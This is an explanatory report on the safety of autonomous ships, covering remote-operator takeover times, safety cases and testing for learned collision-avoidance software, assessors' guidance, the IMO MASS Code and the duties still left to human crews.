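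A lost link also prevents the ship's alarms from reaching shore. An on-call operator could mistake the lack of alarms for an uneventful voyage, so the centre's software needs to raise an alarm whenever it loses contact with a ship.

### Buying time

One way to deal with these delays is to alert the operator earlier, and *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) proposes doing so in stages. In the head-on example, a first notice 12 minutes before a possible collision could show the encounter on the operator's screen, and a later one could prompt the operator to prepare. The operator would then already understand the situation when the software requested a takeover.

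Early notices will often be unnecessary, because most approaching ships turn in good time. Operators may learn to dismiss them, as they may with needless queries about orders. Staging the notices helps only if the first takes very little attention, perhaps a glance, and is easy to tell from the final one. It cannot help with a sudden failure, such as a jammed rudder.

The software can also act while the operator catches up. If the ships are 3 miles apart and one slows from 12 knots to 6, the time before a collision would rise from 7.5 minutes to 10 if the change in speed were instant. A large ship loses speed gradually, so the real gain would be smaller. The ship may not be able to stop in the distance available. IMO's standards generally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to make an emergency stop from close to full speed, which is 4.5 kilometres for the 300-metre ship.

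Slowing down can create a new danger. A stand-on ship that slows without warning may confuse a crew that was planning to pass ahead of it. A ship that stops in a narrow channel may drift aground or block the vessel behind. The software therefore has to choose a holding action that suits the place and the traffic, using the same sensors and tracks that may have caused the alert. Almost any choice will give the operator several minutes in open water with no one nearby, but the operator has to be ready before the ship enters a crowded strait.

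## What evidence would show that a learned system is safe enough?

A shipping company that wants fewer people watching its ships has to show that the software rarely needs human help. The usual way to organise the proof is a safety case. In *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, Rajabally and Wylie cite a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system can operate safely in a given context. They add that safety cases have long been central to regulating nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, but not ships.

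### A safety case for one ferry

Suppose a small ferry crosses a harbour on a fixed route. Its owner wants learned software to handle collision avoidance, with an operator ashore on call. The safety case might contain the following.

| Part | Content for the ferry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this route and within these limits, this version of the software avoids collisions at least as well as the crew it replaces |
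| Operating limits | Visibility above 2 nautical miles, moderate wind, working radar and cameras, a live link to shore |
| Hazards | A kayak that the detector misses, two vessels that require conflicting manoeuvres, fog that arrives in mid-crossing |
| Evidence | Simulated encounters, searches for failures, trials in the harbour, records of overrides |
| Grounds for withdrawing approval | A collision, too many overrides in a month, an untested software update, a new marina beside the route |

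The claim is narrow because nobody could test a claim about all waters and all weather. The grounds for withdrawal matter because the evidence comes from one version of the software in one pattern of traffic, and the argument may no longer hold if either changes.

Developers still need to consider what happens outside the operating limits. Rajabally and Wylie summarise a method from the University of York in which the system must also detect that it has left its limits and stay safe while it does so. The ferry, for example, might meet fog in mid-crossing. The *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) from Bureau Veritas, the French classification society, distinguish a degraded state, in which the system can carry on with a failed camera, from a fallback state, in which safeguards must bring it to minimum risk. A further state covers the failure of those safeguards. Developers who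 test mostly in good conditions will have little evidence of how the system behaves in any of these states.

The limits must also be consistent. In a worked example from Bureau Veritas, the system is intended for international waters and has a limited ability to interpret complex port traffic, yet its permitted areas include ports. A surveyor would have to resolve this inconsistency before they could rely much on any test result.

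### Three million hours without an accident

The most direct evidence would be a long record at sea. Suppose accidents happen at a constant rate of λ per hour and each hour is independent of the others. The probability of no accident in N hours is then e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / N, or about 3/N

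A learned system would have to run for about 3 million hours without an accident before we could be 95% confident that its accident rate is below one per million hours. That would take 342 years for one ship running day and night, or 17 years for twenty ships. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The assumptions are generous. The conditions during the recorded hours have to resemble the future traffic, and an hour in an empty harbour at night is little evidence of how the software will perform on a summer afternoon with forty kayaks. The record also has to reflect the software's performance without human help. If an operator prevented two collisions by overriding the software, the accident-free hours were the result of both and can't justify removing the operator.

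A software update restarts the count of operating hours unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect collision avoidance. That may be easy for a new screen layout but is much harder for a retrained network. If 20 ships receive a new version every three months, each version accumulates about 43,800 hours. Even with no accidents in that time, the record is still consistent with a rate of up to 68 accidents per million hours, which for this fleet is about one a month.

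Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that European rules on marine equipment require approval bodies to consider design changes but don't explicitly require new software tests. Japan's inspection process does include a further risk assessment when modifications require one, according to the Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA).

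Counting near misses would give an answer sooner than counting accidents. Showing that near misses happen less than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours without one, or about two months for 20 ships. But turning that into an accident rate requires knowing how many near misses there are for each accident. The ratio for human crews may not hold for software, which may leave wide gaps around ships it detects and none around those it doesn't.

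Rajabally and Wylie conclude that only continuous operation without accidents can ultimately show that safety assurance was adequate. That is probably right, but a regulator has to decide whether a system is safe enough before it begins operating.

### Thousands of simulated encounters

Simulators can produce encounters much faster than ships meet them at sea, but they cannot produce every possible encounter. If ten features of an encounter, such as speeds, bearings and visibility, can each take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. At 1,000 runs a second, simulating them all would take 116 days.

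Vasanthan and colleagues describe the situations a ship could meet as a distribution with a long tail. Some will probably arise within months, and developers must find these before the ship enters service, while others might arise once in 100 years. Engineers have to decide at what point between these extremes the remaining risk is acceptable.

Japan's official test method uses four kinds of scenario: basic, practical, real-sea and accident (JSTRA, 2026). *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (Yamada, 2026) describes the basic scenarios as encounters between two ships. The practical scenarios add features of actual waters, and engineers build the real-sea scenarios, such as a northbound passage through Tokyo Bay, from past AIS and radar records. A program measures the passing distance, the change in bearing and the ship's track, and captains who know the area also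 judge the manoeuvres.

The 3/N calculation also works for simulated hours, but the bound then applies only to the simulated traffic. If the simulated ships always obey the COLREGs, three million hours without a failure do not show how the system would handle a motorboat that breaks those rules.

### Searching for a failure

Testing a system on random encounters is a slow way to find rare mistakes. Falsification instead searches automatically for cases that break a rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* expresses the COLREGs in logic and uses falsification to produce training encounters. The same technique can test a finished system.

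The rules in the study contain definite numbers. Once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the give-way ship has another 75 seconds to turn at least 20 degrees and 150 seconds to get off the collision course. A program calculates each run's margin, which is positive if the ship obeyed and negative if it didn't. The search then has four steps:

1. The program places the learning ship, one other ship and a destination in positions that could lead to a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter.
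2. A search algorithm varies the other ship's steering and speed. That ship must obey the rules itself, so that any violation comes from the learner.
3. If no rule applies yet, the algorithm looks for movements that would create an encounter. Once a rule applies, it looks for movements that shrink the learner's margin. It stops at a violation or after 320 attempts.
4. The program adds the result to a pool of 1,024 training encounters, replacing the oldest.

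The researchers tried three search algorithms and compared the resulting policies with one trained on random encounters. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 from the search pools. The last column gives the range across the three algorithms.

| Average result | Trained on random encounters | Trained with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Random test: reached the destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
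| Random test: obeyed the rules, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random test: obeyed the rules, runs where one applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Search-pool test: obeyed the rules, runs where one applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The figures for all runs look excellent but are very weak evidence of safety. In 79% of the ordinary policy's random runs, no rule applied, so the ship complied by default. When a rule did apply, the policy broke it more than a fifth of the time. A safety case that quoted only the overall compliance rate of 95.7% would be accurate but seriously misleading.

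The search clearly helped, but the last row probably overstates how much. Its test encounters came from the pools used to train the three searched policies, which gave those policies an advantage. The random test gives a better estimate, and in that test violations fell by about half.

The drawback of this improvement was that the searched policies reached the destination in fewer than half the random runs. The runs appear to last 20 minutes, with the destination roughly 8 to 12 kilometres away, so some of these ships may have made a wide detour and run out of time. A ferry with that record would still be useless, so a safety case has to show that the ferry can do its job while keeping the behaviour that made it safe.

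Every encounter involved two ships, and the learner always had to give way. The researchers avoided larger groups because the rules can then conflict. For instance, a ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it while giving way to another crossing its path. They think extending the method will require formal rules that a ship can always satisfy. A busy harbour produces such conflicts regularly, so the ferry's developers couldn't rely on this test alone.

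A search can prove that a fault exists by finding a counterexample, but finding none in 320 attempts doesn't prove that the system has no faults, because the next attempt might have found one.

### Trials on the water

ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) reports that five consortia in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme ran trials on commercial routes with a tourism boat, coastal container ships and large ferries. The automated ships avoided other vessels, including fishing boats at work, while seafarers aboard supervised.

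Staged harbour trials are too few to measure a low failure rate. Thirty encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The trials are mainly useful for checking the simulator. If a ferry turns more slowly in the harbour than in the simulation, or its camera loses track of a kayak in another boat's wake, then thousands of simulated successes become doubtful. Developers should choose trials that could reveal such differences, even if easier ones would make a better demonstration.

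### Restricting the system while it operates

A runtime monitor overrules dangerous actions during the voyage, as the safety layer did in the Singapore Strait simulations. With a monitor in place, the developer has to show only that it catches the learned planner's bad choices and replaces them with safe ones, not that the planner always chooses well.

Suppose the ferry's planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, regardless of why the planner proposed them. A dangerous manoeuvre then gets through once in a million hours. But if 10% of the dangerous proposals occur because the detector missed a boat, and the monitor uses the same detector, at least one will get through every 10,000 hours, however good the monitor's calculations are. Giving the monitor its own radar would improve safety more than refining its rules.

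The replacement action is also hard to get right. The falsification study recommends a safeguard for deployment but leaves the development of a capable, provably correct fallback controller to future research. It also warns against overly conservative safeguards.

### The tester's new job

When software scores the runs, a human tester no longer watches each one. Vasanthan and colleagues, who work for the classification society DNV, write that the tester instead sets up the process, checks samples, investigates odd results and tries cases suggested by past accidents or known weaknesses. In doing so, the tester learns where the system's limits are. They argue from experience and do not measure how well testers do this work.

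Checking a random sample can miss many mistakes. If the software passes 10,000 runs and a tester replays 100 of them at random without finding a mistake, up to about 300 of the passes (3%) could still be wrong. Testers are more likely to find mistakes if they also replay the passes with the smallest margins and those where the measures disagree, such as a run in which the ship kept a wide gap but weaved all the way.

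Odd results can reveal a whole class of failure. In the falsification study, some margins clustered around −20, a pattern that an average would have hidden. In those runs, the ship attempted no manoeuvre and headed for its destination despite the risk of collision.

The tester also has to question the scoring rules. In the study, a 20-degree turn passes and a 19-degree turn fails, though another ship's crew could hardly tell them apart. A tester with experience at sea may notice that one run passed only because the criterion was poor, and that another failed despite good seamanship.

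Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers take over some of the responsibility that navigators used to have, though a tester's misjudgement can affect a whole fleet.

### The same mistake in training and testing

Suppose an engineer believes that 300 metres is a safe passing distance in the harbour. The training program penalises smaller distances, so the ferry's software learns to pass at 310 metres. The test also uses the 300-metre limit, so the ferry gets a perfect score. If local captains would want 600 metres, more test runs won't reveal the problem, because each run is scored against the engineer's figure.

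The falsification study used the same rules and thresholds to penalise the policy during training and to test it. That is a reasonable way to find out whether the policy learned those rules, but it can't show whether the rules were good.

Labelling errors can go undetected when the same people label the training and test data. If one team overlooks 10% of the distant kayaks in both sets of images, a detector that misses exactly those kayaks will appear to miss none. Similarly, captains who demonstrated manoeuvres for training can repeat their mistakes when they judge the system's results.

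The remedy is to use different people and sources. The ferry's developers could have a second team label the test images with the help of radar, take test encounters from accident reports, and ask captains from another company to judge the runs without telling them which ones humans had steered. The two groups of captains may share habits, so agreement between the groups isn't conclusive, but disagreement would be very informative.

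### What the assessors ask for

Yamada describes ClassNK's requirements, and Bureau Veritas has published guidance specifically on machine learning. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) paid DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) to help national authorities analyse and approve preliminary designs.

| | ClassNK | Bureau Veritas | RBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | The whole navigation system and its parts | The machine-learning system | The planned division of work between people and software |
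| Training data | No separate entry in the list of documents | Documents on collecting and preparing the data | No separate step |
| Main evidence | Scenario tests, captains' judgement, trials that surveyors attend | 18 documents, from operating limits to maintenance | Severity of outcomes and strength of safeguards |

According to Yamada, the system's supplier must provide a risk assessment and test results, the company that installs it must provide the operating limits and records of software versions, and the shipowner must provide manuals for operation and maintenance. ClassNK can demand anything else it considers necessary, which could include the training data. ClassNK's method assesses the ship's behaviour well, but it would reveal a detector's weakness only if a scenario or trial happened to trigger it.

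Bureau Veritas instead asks how developers collected and prepared the data, who labelled it, how they evaluated the model and how they will monitor it in service. But its guidance excludes the integration of a learned system into a larger one, where a failure to detect a kayak can lead to a collision. It also excludes language models, so it wouldn't cover one that reads navigation warnings. The ferry would need both kinds of scrutiny.

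*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out RBAT's 19 steps in five parts. Assessors describe how the ship uses automation, analyse the hazards, analyse the safeguards, evaluate the risk and decide how to reduce it. For the ferry, one action would be "adjust speed", and one unsafe condition would be a failure to slow down near the berth. Assessors describe the worst credible outcome, rank its severity and estimate how often the ferry is exposed to the conditions that make it possible. They then ask what would prevent the accident.

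An ordinary risk assessment would multiply a failure's severity by its probability. RBAT's standard approach omits the probability because there is no good way to determine it for software design faults. Instead, it ranks how effective the safeguards are, and it counts a safeguard only if the original failure doesn't disable it. A monitor that relies on the same detector as the system it checks would therefore not count as a safeguard against that detector missing a boat.

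Rajabally and Wylie approve of this because it lets assessors judge a risk without inventing a number for it. Someone still has to decide whether an on-call operator is a strong or weak safeguard, though, and the takeover studies suggest that this depends heavily on how many minutes are available. RBAT is best at showing which safeguards a ship needs, but it can't replace tests of whether they work.

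The documents also use different terms for the same thing. When an operator steps in only after an alert, Bureau Veritas calls the arrangement "human-out-of-the-loop", while Kvinnesland and colleagues call it "passive" supervision. Rajabally and Wylie found that guidance from several classification societies covers different topics and uses inconsistent terms. A company that satisfies one assessor may therefore have to rewrite its safety argument for the next.

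### "As safe as a conventional ship"

RBAT is intended to assess whether automation is at least as safe as conventional shipping. Vasanthan and colleagues call this the equivalence principle and note that several classification societies have adopted it. They also point out that human behaviour is hard to measure, so there is no firm baseline for comparison.

Accident statistics give a weak baseline for judging the software. Suppose crewed ferries on similar routes had four collisions in 2 million hours. The estimated rate is two per million hours, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.1. Showing that the software's rate is below the upper end of that interval takes about 600,000 hours without a collision, and the lower end takes about 5.5 million.

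Statistics on the causes of accidents don't help much in showing that a learned system is safe enough. Rajabally and Wylie report that the human element influenced 81.1% of the contributing factors in European marine accidents from 2014 to 2021. The figure covers only accidents that people failed to prevent, and nobody counts the collisions that an alert officer avoided, so it can't be read as the share that automation could remove.

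A risk-analysis manual from JSTRA assumes that conventional ships are safe enough and analyses only what differs on an autonomous ship. This saves a great deal of work on hulls and engines that haven't changed. The method needs care where an unchanged part relied on people, because an engine fire is a different hazard on a ship with nobody aboard to fight it.

Even a well-measured average would not settle whose safety counts. The ferry could have fewer collisions with large ships but more with kayaks, and still match its old crew overall. Its manoeuvres might also confuse other crews and cause accidents in which it takes no part. Rajabally and Wylie observe that equivalence is less demanding than the engineering convention of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that convention, the owner would have to fit a second radar if the cost was reasonable, even if the ferry was already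 as safe as it had been with its old crew.

For a fixed route, a regulator could ask for something more specific than general equivalence. The ferry's present captains and the software could handle the same simulated encounters, and independent captains could score both without knowing which was which. The software would have to do at least as well as the captains in every important kind of encounter, including those with kayaks. Captains are more alert in a simulator than in daily service, so this would set the standard somewhat above everyday practice, but it seems reasonable to err on the strict side.

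## Which safety duties do the rules and ships in service leave to people?

Even if the ferry's safety case proves that its software avoids collisions well enough, somebody still has to approve the route, answer distress calls and deal with a fire. The first international rules for autonomous ships leave much of this work to people, and some of it depends on equipment that few ships carry.

### A voluntary code for cargo ships

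IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so its provisions use "should", and each government decides whether to apply them. It covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which in practice means those of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. It does not cover passenger ferries or warships. The Code supplements the existing treaties, so an autonomous ship must still follow the COLREGs and has no privilege over other ships.

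IMO wants to gather experience before it makes the rules binding. Under the timetable in MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, a committee session in December 2026 is due to start work on a framework for collecting that experience. Drafting of a mandatory code follows in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the same years for adoption and entry into force. IMO plans only to develop the binding version in 2028, although The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) suggested that the Code could become mandatory as early as that year.

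### Functions instead of degrees

MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes a range from automation with a crew aboard to ships that make decisions independently. This range closely resembles the four degrees of autonomy that IMO used when it reviewed its treaties, but the adopted Code doesn't use them. Instead, the company must state for each function whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs it, who supervises it and where they are. These details can change during a voyage.

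The ship's safety certificate comes with a record that sets this out in a table. For an imaginary container ship with a small crew, part of the table might look like this.

| Voyage phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Collision avoidance | Officer on watch, aboard | Master, aboard |
| Open water | Collision avoidance | Software, aboard | Officer on watch, aboard |
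| Open water | Engine control | Software, aboard | Remote operator, ashore |

No single degree of autonomy would describe this ship. The table is also more useful to a surveyor because it shows that nobody ashore supervises collision avoidance. But "supervised by" could mean continuous supervision or being on call, so the surveyor still has to find out which.

### What the master has to approve

The IMO Code makes a human master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, regardless of how much the ship's software does. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment. Before taking over, a new master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation.

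A master may work ashore when no one is aboard, but should be on the ship if it carries crew or anyone else. This seems to rule out commanding a ship from an office while two engineers aboard look after the machinery. Read literally, the rule would also require a master aboard if a single technician sailed with the ship.

The Code doesn't specify whether one master may be responsible for two ships at once, and it sets no maximum number of ships per remote operator. Under the Code, however, adding a second ship to a centre may require a review of the original approval. Each flag state therefore decides how many ships one master or remote operator may handle.

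The navigation software should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked that it is correct and approved it. Avoiding another ship is a separate function, for which the software may leave the planned track within limits people have set in advance. It should alert the master if a larger change is needed. In the earlier example of an obstruction ahead, a one-mile detour might fall within those limits, but a different channel that adds nine miles almost certainly would not. If the master might not answer in time, the company should get that channel approved as an alternative before the ship sails.

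People should also be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. A stop button that sends a request to the navigation software would not be independent, because it might not work if the software froze.

An operator who takes control immediately may not know what to do, so the Code calls for "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation first. It doesn't specify a number of minutes, which leaves the phrase as vague as it is in the COLREGs, where that vagueness makes it hard to program. Under the Code, the people responsible should also always be ready to take over without risk to the task. Given the takeover times in experiments and surveys, an on-call operator with several ships could hardly meet that standard unless the software can reliably keep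 each ship safe for several minutes without help.

### Operating limits and the centre ashore

Each automated function has its own operational design domain. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which covers everything the ship can safely cope with, including foreseeable failures. The possible limits that IMO lists include wind, visibility, radio coverage and the number of other ships within six nautical miles.

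Like the Bureau Veritas guidance, the Code separates a degraded state, in which the ship may continue, from a fallback state. When the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter the fallback state and notify the people responsible. If the fallback is to stop, a large ship may spend several minutes outside its envelope before it has stopped.

The software should be able to detect when it has left its design domain. This is fairly easy when the limit is wind, which an instrument can measure, but much harder when a detector misclassifies an unfamiliar hazard with high confidence.

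A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which one has it. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that the international convention on seafarers' training requires. If someone breaks into the centre's systems, the ship should be able to cut the connection and enter a fallback state until a secure location can take control.

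The ship should keep its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the software and the operators did. That should be long enough for an investigation that starts promptly. A pattern of rare mistakes may take months to appear, so a company that wants to retrain its software using operators' overrides should keep the data much longer.

### National law still assumes a crew

A voluntary code cannot change a country's own laws. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) has guided local officers since June, but it is not a rule and does not implement the MASS Code.

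The Coast Guard acknowledges that no specific regulations on autonomous technology exist for vessels not subject to its inspection, which include many small survey craft. Its port captains can restrict an operation they consider risky. The guidance encourages owners to notify the captains in advance and explain how the vessel will keep a lookout, what happens if the link fails and how they have trained the operators.

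Owners don't always coordinate uncrewed operations with port captains. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) describes several uncoordinated operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports. The Coast Guard responded by strongly recommending early notice. There seems to be a good case for making notice compulsory, because port captains cannot assess a vessel they don't know about.

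For inspected vessels, U.S. Coast Guard officers may allow trials of automation under human supervision, but they may not approve a crew below the legal minimum. Coast Guard guidance encourages owners to record hours of use, alarms, maintenance and efficiencies gained. It doesn't mention human overrides of the automation by name, although records of them would probably reveal more about safety than anything on the list.

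The US Coast Guard has little freedom to relax crewing rules for autonomous ships. MarineLink's *The Challenges and Rewards of Pushing Ahead with Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports testimony to Congress by Andrew Von Ah of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. US law sets minimum crews by tonnage and requires each vessel to have a credentialed master. Coast Guard officials told his office that they could not waive such requirements for autonomous vessels, apart from a narrow exception for recovering rockets at sea. A cargo ship with nobody aboard could therefore comply fully with the MASS Code and still not be approved under the US flag.

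The industry's expectations have also shifted from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations, according to *MASS Momentum* by Kei (2026), a vice-president of the American Bureau of Shipping.

### Japan's ships and the other 24 minutes

Four ships now have certificates for automated navigation under Japan's MEGURI2040 programme. For such ships, Japan's inspections matter more than the MASS Code, because the Code doesn't automatically cover domestic routes or passenger ferries, and the programme's trials have involved both.

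A ship's certificate doesn't show how much work people still do. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which parts of the voyage the software handles, in what weather and traffic, and how often someone aboard or ashore steps in. Override counts for the four ships don't seem to be public.

The best-known figures come from the container ship Suzaku's trial voyage in 2022. According to MarineLink, the automated system was active for 99% of 40 hours and carried out 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg alone. The system could therefore work for long periods in busy water, which is an achievement.

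The remaining 1% is 24 minutes, or 12 to 36 if someone rounded the percentage to the nearest whole number. The crew might have spent that time steering through a harbour entrance, as planned. The same percentage would also fit a more alarming voyage, in which they took over 24 times for a minute each because the software was about to steer the ship into something.

The share of time that software controls a ship is a poor measure of safety because danger is unevenly spread over a voyage. The ship may spend hours in water where almost any course is safe, then a few minutes in which one bad decision would cause a collision. If people take over for those minutes, the software can be in control for close to 100% of the voyage without ever facing the hardest decisions.

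The count of manoeuvres has similar problems. One encounter could produce a single large turn or five small ones, and five would look like more experience even though Rule 8 discourages a string of small changes. The count also leaves out any manoeuvre the software should have made but didn't. Even if all 107 were independent and went perfectly, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. That would mean roughly three failures per leg at the outbound leg's rate of manoeuvres.

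A log of the twenty-four minutes of takeovers would be more useful than either number and would probably fit on one page. For each takeover, it could give the time and place, whether the crew had planned it, how close the nearest ship was, and what the software would have done next.

### Would removing people remove human error?

The European figure of 81.1% for human error that Rajabally and Wylie cite is a share of contributing factors, not of accidents. A tired officer, a broken radar and a badly designed alarm may all contribute to one collision, and replacing the officer would leave the other two. The figure therefore does not support the argument, often made by supporters of autonomous ships, that human error causes about 80% of accidents and that taking people off ships should prevent most of them.

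Such figures also leave out the accidents that people prevent, and counting these can change the comparison completely. Suppose that, over a set of voyages, crews cause 8 accidents by their own mistakes. They also face 100 dangerous situations that they did not cause, such as engine failures and other ships' errors, and resolve 98 of them. The other 2 end in accidents, making 10 in total, 80% of them due to human error. The table compares this with two versions of an uncrewed ship, on the generous assumption that its software never creates a dangerous situation.

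| | Crew | Software that resolves 95% | Software that resolves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from the crew's own mistakes | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents from the other 100 situations | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Removing the crew halves the number of accidents in one case and raises it by half in the other. The 80% figure is the same in both, so determining which case is right depends on the 98 instead.

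Automation also moves some human errors elsewhere. Someone can mislabel a kayak, set a safe distance that is too small, or send a command to the wrong ship. An investigator could reasonably call any of these human error, so 80% of an uncrewed fleet's accidents might still be attributed to it.

The strongest reply is that machines don't get tired. Joseph DeFlorio, a US Army lawyer whom MarineLink quotes, argues that autonomous systems can monitor hazards and respond precisely, which reduces accidents from fatigue and error. He is surely right about some accidents. A radar program works as well at four in the morning as at noon, and it doesn't leave the bridge. Developers can also correct a software fault on every ship at once, whereas each new officer has to learn from scratch.

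But this argument only supports adding automation, because a ship can have both the tireless radar program and the officer. To justify removing the officer, supporters would have to show that the officer adds little once the program is there. That may be true on some routes, partly because people pay less attention when they supervise reliable automation, but showing it would require evidence about those routes, which the 80% figure does not provide.

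The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended national standards for uncrewed vessels after a collision on Lake Erie, according to The Waterways Journal's *NTSB Recommends Stronger Uncrewed Vessel Standards* (2026). Its concerns included visibility. The recommendation fits the gap that the Coast Guard acknowledges for uninspected vessels. One collision cannot show whether uncrewed vessels are more or less dangerous than crewed ones. Investigators would also need to know how many hours uncrewed vessels operate.

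### Who answers for a failure?

The people who make the last mistakes before a collision are usually aboard if the ship is conventional, but may work for four different organisations if it is autonomous. The table covers a hypothetical collision in which an uncrewed cargo ship hits a motorboat while the cargo ship's master is on duty in a remote operations centre. It shows how each party might have contributed and which provision of the IMO Code applies.

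| Party | Possible contribution | What the Code expects |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | An update made the detector miss small boats | Auditable software, traceable to those who developed it |
| Shipping company | It assigned too few people to a busy period | Enough qualified people, including for emergencies |
| Operator of the centre | The screen showed an old picture without a warning | Timely, accurate information and a display of the link's status |
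| Master | The order to turn came too late | Responsibility for safe operation at all times |

The flag state also has a part, because it approved the arrangement.

Other treaties and national laws, not the Code, determine who pays for damage and who faces prosecution. National laws vary, and DeFlorio considers this variation, including differences in accident liability rules, the main obstacle to autonomous shipping worldwide.

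A good reason to keep one master responsible is that, in an emergency, someone has to be able to give orders without first consulting the supplier and the company, and everyone else has to know whose orders to follow. But the master may then be blamed for failures that no master could have prevented. If a ship needs two minutes to turn and the alert comes 20 seconds before a collision, the master cannot turn it in time, despite having authority over it.

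The Code offers some protection against this, because it also says that the master should have the means to intervene. A fair investigation would therefore start by establishing what the master could still have done when the alert arrived. If the master could have done nothing useful, the investigators should look at the people who designed the alert, approved the update and set the staffing.

To do that, they need more than the ship's log, which may show that the detector missed the motorboat but not why. The reason may lie in labels that a contractor drew two years earlier. The Code calls for both software and data sources to be auditable, and the data sources could reasonably include those labels. A shipping company would be wise to secure access to the labels in its contract with the supplier, since a voluntary code gives it no right to demand them after an accident.

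### Listening, anchoring and towing

Much of a crew's safety work doesn't involve choosing a course, though some of it, such as listening, is still part of navigation. The COLREGs require a lookout by hearing, and a crew in fog may first notice another ship by its whistle. The Maritime Executive noted that most autonomous navigation systems cannot evaluate sounds or radio calls, and that a February draft of the Code set no specific standard for doing so. The adopted text doesn't set one either, although it requires compliance with the COLREGs. Until systems can do this reliably, a person has to listen, either aboard or through microphones and a radio link.

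Anchoring and towing normally need people on deck, although they look easier to automate. A crew releases the anchor's fastenings, works the brake and handles heavy lines in rough seas. Under the Code, software or a remote operator should be able to drop the anchor in an emergency, and the ship's emergency towing gear should work without a crew if there is no other quick way to deploy it. The Maritime Executive expects suppliers to need years of further development to meet requirements like these.

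### Fire, repair and rescue

Sensors can detect a fire, and fixed systems can flood a compartment with gas or water. The IMO Code calls for independent means of detecting and confirming a fire, remote control of the extinguishing systems, and ways to monitor the temperature in neighbouring spaces. If one compartment catches fire, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state.

This replaces the first part of a crew's response better than the later parts. A crew can also open a locker to look for smouldering cargo, cool a hot wall with a hose and return an hour later to check that the fire has not restarted. On a ship with no crew, these jobs have to wait for outside firefighters, who may be many hours away. But nobody aboard is in danger, so a company may reasonably accept more damage to the ship, though not more danger to other ships or the coast.

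Repair is a less dramatic but more frequent problem. Remote staff can restart a program or switch to a spare pump, but they can't replace a cracked pipe. An uncrewed ship therefore has to carry enough spare equipment to reach port without repairs.

Suppose a ship needs at least one working cooling pump during a ten-day voyage, and each pump fails independently once in 2,000 running hours on average. With two pumps running and nobody to repair them, the ship loses both on about one voyage in 78. If an engineer on board can repair any failed pump within six hours, both pumps are out at the same time on only about one voyage in 1,400. Adding a third pump to the uncrewed ship reduces its risk of losing all its pumps to about one voyage in 690, still twice the risk with two pumps and an engineer. These figures assume that the engineer always succeeds and that nothing, such as dirty fuel or seaweed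 in the intake, disables all the pumps at once.

Rescue is the hardest duty to automate. The master's obligation to help people in distress still applies when the master is ashore. The Code calls for a plan specific to the ship, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place where survivors can stay and talk to the remote operations centre.

A remote master could bring the ship near someone in the water, lower a ladder or net, and guide other rescuers there. A healthy swimmer might then climb aboard. Someone who is unconscious, injured or too cold to grip a rope needs another person to go down and lift them out, and then needs first aid. A flag state reviewing a ship's rescue plan should ask what the plan provides for that person. A plan to call another ship works only if a crew is close enough to arrive in time.
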